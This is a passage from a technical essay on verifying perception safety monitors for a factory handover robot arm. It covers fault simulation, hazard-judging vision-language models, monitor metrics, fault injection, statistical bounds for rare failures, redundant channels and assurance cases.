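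In each simulated run, the monitor either works normally or has a fault of random severity that starts at a random time:

| Fault | How to simulate it | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Divide the monitor's risk by up to ten | More near-misses than the risk implies |
| Delay | Supply images up to two-thirds of a second old | Timestamps and prediction errors |
| Blindness | Delete a worker from the detector's output | A laser scanner that still detects legs |

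The policy receives the monitor's risk and the signs in the last column, including their values over the past few seconds, but not the fault itself. The critic, a network that rates the policy's actions during training, can receive the true fault because the arm doesn't need the critic afterwards. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) found that giving the critic the true fault was the main reason its simulated robots could cope with failing thrusters without fault sensors.

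The simulator should base the penalty for harm on the workers' true positions, not the monitor's output. Otherwise, the policy would receive no penalty for harm in the monitor's blind spots. With the earlier losses of 1,000 for a collision, 1 for a stop and 0.2 for slowing down, the simulator can penalize every stop, needless or not, because a stop that prevents a collision avoids a loss far larger than its own penalty.

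Training needs many more faults than a real factory has, and this can make the policy too cautious. Suppose a blurred image occurs in 80% of runs with a faulty monitor and 5% of runs with a healthy one. If half the training runs are faulty, a blurred image means a 94% chance of a fault. If only 1% of real runs are faulty, a blurred image means a 14% chance. Engineers can correct for this by giving each healthy run 99 times the weight of a faulty one, if they know roughly how common faults are.

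Collisions would also be rare in ordinary simulated runs. Eisele and colleagues dealt with this by starting 30–45% of the filter's training runs shortly before an earlier failure. Without these and other specially chosen starting points, failures increased. Once the arm has trained on random faults, a second program could search for combinations of faults that the arm handles badly, and engineers could add those to the training.

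Engineers should keep some faults out of training and use them only for evaluation. *CAPABLE*, for example, excludes the failure of one joint from every stage of training. For the arm, engineers could hold back a frozen camera and a detector that misses reflective clothing. If the arm slows down for those too, it has learned something more general than how to recognise the faults it trained on. But no training can teach it to respond to a fault that doesn't affect its inputs. If none of the arm's sensors detects a worker crouching beside a rack, the policy can only learn to be slower near racks in general.

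### Vision-language models as judges of hazards

A simulator can penalise only the harms that its designers have included. If they thought only of collisions, a bracket's sharp edge would carry no penalty. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, might recognise such hazards without anyone listing them first.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a test of this ability called ASIMOV-2.0. Models must estimate how likely and how severe an injury is, find the last moment in a video when someone could have prevented it, and respect the limits of a particular robot, such as a gripper that is only a simple clamp. When they had to combine such limits with physics and images, every model tested, all from around September 2025, violated at least 30% of the constraints. Newer models probably do better.

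More recent tests are closer to what a safety monitor does. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can detect when robots act dangerously in household videos, and the model doesn't have to plan a response. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that whether a model accepts or refuses an instruction is too simple a measure. It also tests whether the model can choose between letting the robot recover by itself and handing control to a person.

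Even good judgement about scenes and instructions doesn't check an action against physical limits. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *From bits to atoms* that a harmlessly worded instruction can lead to a dangerous movement. A model might reasonably approve "hand her the housing" even though the arm is moving too fast to be so close to the worker. Feng and colleagues recommend also checking actions against physical constraints and adding hardware safeguards.

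A useful judge also has to decline to answer when it lacks information. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests this with questions about images. Under its instructions, the model must abstain if the evidence is hidden, blurred or outside the picture, and must not assume a temperature or weight. For the handover arm, an ordinary camera image can't show whether a housing is cool enough to hold. Declining too often is also a failure, because a model that abstained on every image would be useless.

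The training procedure could treat the model's abstention as another sign that the monitor is unreliable. If the model abstains because it can't detect the worker's hands, the arm has a reason to slow down even when the monitor reports a low risk. A large model may take longer than the 67 milliseconds between the arm's decisions, so it would suit slower checks, such as inspecting a part before the arm offers it. It could also search recorded handovers for hazards missing from the simulator, and a person would check its findings before engineers added them to the training.

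## How can such behaviour be tested and verified?

A detector that misses fewer people doesn't by itself make the handover arm safer, because harm also depends on when the arm slows down and where it stops. Gao and colleagues note that measuring perception accuracy doesn't show what a robot does after a corrupted image or a missed deadline. Engineers therefore have to test the detector, the filter and the task policy together, then work out how much confidence the results justify.

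### Measuring the monitor and the robot together

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. Safety gain is the harm a monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the work lost. If S is the robot's safety score over a set of scenarios and M is its score for useful work, then

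$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{monitored}} - S_{\text{unmonitored}},$$
$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{monitored}},$$
$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{unmonitored}} - M_{\text{monitored}},$$

where "perfect" refers to the same robot with perception that never errs. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to all the harm that perception errors would cause without a monitor.

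A simulator can supply these scores. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes studies that replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor. For the handover arm, engineers could also compare a filter that trusts its detector with one that can doubt it. Suppose they simulate 1,000 handovers with steam on the lens (the figures are invented):

| | Collisions | Parts delivered |
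|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20 | 980 |
| Filter that trusts the detector | 12 | 940 |
| Filter that can doubt the detector | 4 | 800 |
| Perfect detector | 0 | 1,000 |

The doubting filter has a safety gain of 16 collisions, a residual hazard of 4 and an availability cost of 180 parts. Doubt alone prevents 8 collisions and reduces deliveries by 140 parts, which is worthwhile if a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a missed delivery. But an arm that always moved slowly might do equally well in steam, so engineers should repeat the comparison with a clean lens, where well-placed doubt should barely reduce deliveries.

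### Why detection accuracy misleads

Guerin and colleagues scored one monitor in two ways, using 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The simulations covered twelve kinds of image fault, including smoke and sun flare. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if a detection appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

The monitor looked good when scored image by image, catching about three-quarters of the detector's errors and wrongly rejecting 6.5% of images. But it prevented only half of the accidents, apparently four out of eight, and reduced driving time by 80%. A single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A car that could check again and drive on would have lost less time, so the 80% loss depends partly on the fallback, which image-by-image scoring doesn't measure.

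False alarms can also reduce safety. In a test of emergency drone landings, the monitor detected about 80% of the unsafe landing zones but reduced the hazard of the landings by only about a third. When it rejected a safe zone, the drone might have no better option than to open a parachute where it was.

Tests of whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar images are even less direct. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) found that very good results on such tests can give a false impression of safety, because a detector may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

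Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the three measures to camera images from real roads. They counted an error as hazardous if the detector missed a stopped car ahead. These are three of the five monitors they compared, with each figure as a share of all images:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
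| Random choice | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Their own, based on readable rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

Salvi and colleagues' monitor caught none of the hazardous misses in this test, although they conclude that it improves safety with few drawbacks. The neural network caught about 85% of these misses, but it rejected 77% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 77% of them.

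The test contained only about a dozen hazardous images, too few to rank the monitors. Safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%. The safest conclusion is that no monitor clearly did better than chance at finding the errors that mattered.

### Injecting faults on purpose

Detector faults are rare in ordinary operation, so engineers have to create them. For the handover arm, they could delete the worker from 1%, 10%, 50% or all of the detector's outputs as the arm approaches her, and record when the arm slows down.

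The arm has a deadline. Suppose the fault begins when the worker is 2 metres away and she and the gripper are closing at 2.6 metres per second. With the required separation of 1.05 metres from the previous example, the arm has to start stopping within

$$\frac{2 - 1.05}{2.6} \approx 0.37 \text{ seconds},$$

or about five decisions. An arm that notices the fault after a second has noticed it too late, even if a log of detected faults counts this as a success. The record should therefore include the arm's speed and distance when it first slowed, any contact, and how long it took to return to normal speed after the fault ended.

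A more severe fault can be harder to notice. If a robot arm's detector misses a worker in half the images, the box marking her position flickers, and a simple consistency check can reveal the problem. If it misses her in every image, the output looks like an empty aisle, and the arm needs another sensor to find her. Engineers therefore have to test the full range of fault severity, not just the worst case.

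Engineers also have to choose where to insert the fault. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserts it between perception and control, which avoids simulating realistic sensor data. But deleting a bounding box there leaves the camera image clean, so engineers have to degrade the image itself to test a lens check. They also have to choose how quickly the fault develops. The simulator in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) can make a sensor, motor or gripper fail suddenly or gradually. Steam that builds up gradually could be the harder test for an arm that adjusts its thresholds to recent data, because the arm may adjust to the steam too.

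*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two robot policies on six simulated manipulation tasks with eight types of fault. One fault made the robot release an object before the receiver was ready, an error the handover arm could plausibly make. The method first verifies that the fault occurred during the run. Without this check, a test in which the fault never took effect would look like a pass. The method produced valid evidence for 63 of the 74 combinations of task, policy and fault tried.

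Scoring safety separately from task success revealed 82 runs in which the robot completed its task but violated a safety requirement. All of these runs would have passed a test that counted only delivered parts.

Tests also need to vary the worker's behaviour. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, describes how Huck and colleagues search in simulation for unexpected human actions that lead to hazards. For the arm, such a search might find a worker who reaches back for a bracket she has just refused. Engineers also need control runs with no fault, and runs with a harmless change such as a new poster on the wall. If the arm slows down for the poster, it has learned to react to novelty in general.

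### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the arm passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Sixty clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 5%. To show that the arm has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, engineers need three million hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would accumulate those hours in about 188 days. The factory's 40 arms, at 6,000 hours a year each, would take twelve and a half years.

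One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A software change may restart the count, because the earlier hours were recorded with different software. If the fleet gets an update every 30 days, it collects only 480,000 hours with each version, enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 160,000 hours. Rabanser and colleagues cite a much stricter aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The 1,000 robots would need more than 500 years to demonstrate a comparable rate.

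The hours also have to resemble future use. Three million hours in empty aisles would say little about handovers.

Fault injection can shorten testing by splitting the safety claim in two. Suppose records show that a fault blinds the detector less than once in 1,000 hours, and that the arm fails to respond safely to fewer than one in 1,000 such faults. Together, these rates give less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Supporting the second claim takes only 3,000 injected faults without a failure, which a simulator might run overnight. But the calculation assumes that injected faults resemble real ones, and it leaves out faults nobody thought to inject.

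### What a proof delivers

A proof can cover situations that no test has reached, but the guarantee may be weak. The shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, which allows only actions that are safe across a range of detector error rates, has this guarantee:

$$P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H.$$

Here β is the required probability that a shield with perfect perception would also allow an allowed action, and γ is the probability that such an action keeps the robot in the safe region for one more step. Each step multiplies the bound by βγ, so it falls quickly. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it is 36% after 20 steps and 0.6% after 100. At the arm's 15 decisions a second, 100 steps take less than seven seconds. A 99% guarantee over that time would require a β of 0.9999.

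The shield can perform much better than its proven bound. With β at 0.95, 66% of the simulated aircraft runs in TaxiNet avoided failure for 20 steps. Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge that the bound can become vacuous while measured safety stays high. However, the 66% is a test result, and the proof does not guarantee it.

The guarantee also holds only with probability λ, because the labelled images may have given misleading error rates. TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 possible detector outputs, so there are 256 error-rate intervals. To be 95% sure that all of them contain the true rates, engineers who divide the remaining 5% equally can allow each interval only about a 0.02% chance of being wrong. This makes the intervals wider and the shield more cautious.

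### Verifying a learned safety value

A network that estimates safety values has no such formula, so engineers verify it by sampling. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction to find a correction δ. The robot then treats a state as safe only if the state's learned value exceeds δ. With a chosen confidence, at most a fraction ε of the states treated as safe are unsafe.

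In the simplest test, engineers draw random states with values above δ, run the learned fallback policy from each, and check for failures. If about 3,000 states produce no failures, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that ε is below 0.1%. But the unsafe 0.1% could all be states where the gripper is next to a hand, and if the arm spends much of its day in those states, its actual failure rate could be far higher than 0.1%.

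Tabbara and colleagues instead verify whole runs of the finished filter, so their samples reflect the states the filter actually visits. Suppose engineers record the smallest separation between gripper and hand in each of 99 fresh runs, and the lowest of these is 3 centimetres. Another run of the same kind has at most a 1% chance of coming closer than the closest recorded run. That 1% is an average over the sets of runs they might have recorded. For the set they did record, they can be 95% confident that the chance is at most about 3%.

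*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares conformal prediction with scenario optimisation, which fits a region to sampled runs and may discard a few of them. With suitable settings, both methods produce the same region and the same numerical bound, so it is easy to miss that their guarantees mean different things. Scenario optimisation bounds the region's error given the data that engineers observed.

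Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst case. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set can contain a future outcome with the promised probability without closely matching the full set of possible outcomes. A region that contains 99.9% of a worker's hand positions may still end half a metre short of where her hand goes when she stumbles.

The samples also need reliable ground truth. If engineers verify the safety value in the same world model used to train it, a wrong prediction about braking will make both the value and the test wrong. The ground truth needs to come from physical runs or a simulator with independent physics.

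### Who monitors the monitor?

If the arm needs a second monitor to detect errors in the first, the second may need a third. Adding monitors is worthwhile only if they fail for different reasons.

Suppose two channels each miss 1 hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard once in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a cause that defeats both channels, the rate is

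$$0.1 \times 0.001 + (0.9 \times 0.001)^2 \approx 0.0001,$$

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes, so improving either channel against its other errors would hardly help. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of one channel's misses also defeat the other, engineers need about 300 of those misses, all caught by the other channel. Ordinary use would supply them only once in 300,000 hazards, which is another reason to inject faults.

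Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors for a runway detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude, one checked image statistics such as brightness, and one checked the detector's internal activity. Together, they caught about half of the detector's errors on ordinary images, but they also rejected correct results on 31% of all images.

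The researchers then added noise to the images. With medium noise, the detector was wrong on 60% of them, and the monitor of its internal activity caught only about 6% of those errors, evidently because the noise had disturbed the signals it relied on. The image-statistics monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. With medium frosted blur, it caught just 16% of the errors, and no monitor was best against every fault.

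A model's own explanation is an even less independent check. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, studied a driving model that writes a reason for each path it plans, and tested whether a monitor could compare the two. People judged a third of 150 stated reasons unreliable, mostly because the reasons misdescribed the scene. Among the other 100 cases, 27% of paths that didn't match the stated reason were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that did. The comparison is therefore informative, but two of the nine unsafe paths matched their reasons. The monitor also often raised false alarms, and it needs another AI model to judge the match, so someone would have to check that model too.

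The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way to end this regress in 2012. They considered a complex channel A paired with a channel B so simple that it may have no faults at all. They replaced the question of how often B fails with the probability that B is imperfect:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ is imperfect}).$$

Engineers usually can't multiply the failure rates of two channels, A and B, because a hazard that is hard for one to detect is often hard for the other. But whether B contains a fault is fixed by its design and doesn't depend on which hazard A faces. So if A misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that B has any fault, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million.

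For the handover arm, B could be a laser scanner that stops the arm if anything inside a fixed zone reflects the beam. Engineers could check that single rule exhaustively. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* describes a larger example, a safety controller for collaborative manufacturing that Gleirscher and colleagues built using automatic synthesis, formal verification and testing. But B has to detect people perfectly, as well as follow its rule. If dark overalls can absorb the beam, the scanner is imperfect, however simple its software is. The argument works only if the factory also controls what people wear, or chooses a scanner that detects the darkest permitted clothing.

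The part of the arm's software that estimates how reliable the detector is needs less scrutiny if it can only slow the arm. Engineers can then verify its limits without proving that its neural network is right. They have to prove that a few lines of code keep its output between 0 and 1 before multiplying the speed limit by it, and that the fallback stays safe at any lower speed. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes a camera unit that follows a similar principle. The unit never acts on the robot and only recommends zones, which a safety engineer reviews. The companies that tested it made this a condition for allowing it into a working cell. The unit can't shrink a protective zone by itself, though an engineer could still approve a bad recommendation.

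### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a top-level claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence or a stated assumption. For the handover arm, the top-level claim might be that the arm injures workers less often than an agreed rate. The smaller claims would cover the list of hazards, the detector's misses, the arm's response to faults, the scanner and the fallback. Gao and colleagues similarly ask for a traceable link from each hazard to a tested requirement and an observed outcome, instead of one overall safety score.

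Salvi and colleagues give a small worked example for a car that comes up behind a stopped one. They multiply three figures:

| Claim | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the detector misses the stopped car in an image | 0.23 |
| Chance that an image contains a new stopped car, at one every 500 metres | 0.0022 |
| Chance that a miss leads to a crash | 1 |
| Product, per image | 0.00051 |

At ten images a second, this would mean a crash about every three minutes. The figure is so high because it rests on the cautious assumption that every miss causes a crash. In the example, the car crashes only after 14 misses in a row. If the misses were independent, that would happen about once in a billion encounters. But the glare or darkness that hides a car in one image will probably hide it in the next, so the true rate lies somewhere in an enormous range. Writing the argument out shows that the engineers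 need data on how long misses last, which a better average miss rate can't replace.

An assurance case can also be wrong because it omits a hazard or relies on weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend documenting the operating assumptions, test conditions, uncertainty bounds, fallback behaviour and known limitations. They view assurance as continuing throughout a system's life and suggest that a robot should check whether the assumptions behind its safety requirements still hold.

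### Monitoring after deployment

Engineers can check each assumption in the case against measurements from the factory. Suppose they assumed that the camera and the scanner disagree in at most 2 of every 1,000 encounters with workers. If 40 arms each have ten encounters an hour for 16 hours a day, the engineers should expect at most about 13 disagreements a day. Forty in one day would be too many to explain by chance. The engineers could then limit every arm to a lower speed until they find the cause, which may be as simple as overalls from a new supplier.

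A count of disagreements won't reveal a worker whom both sensors missed. To find such misses, people have to label a random sample of recordings in which no alarm sounded, and ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Scheduled tests take less work. If each of the 40 arms approaches a mannequin once per shift, with two shifts a day, they complete 3,000 tests in about 38 days. The engineers can change the mannequin's clothing and posture from week to week, including a crouch beside the rack.

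After a software update, the engineers can first rerun the recorded faults in simulation and compare the new version's reactions with the old one's. They can then run the new detector on the arms for several weeks without letting it control them, and examine every encounter in which it would have acted differently. This won't restore the lost hours of clean operation, but it focuses the checking on the cases that the update changed.
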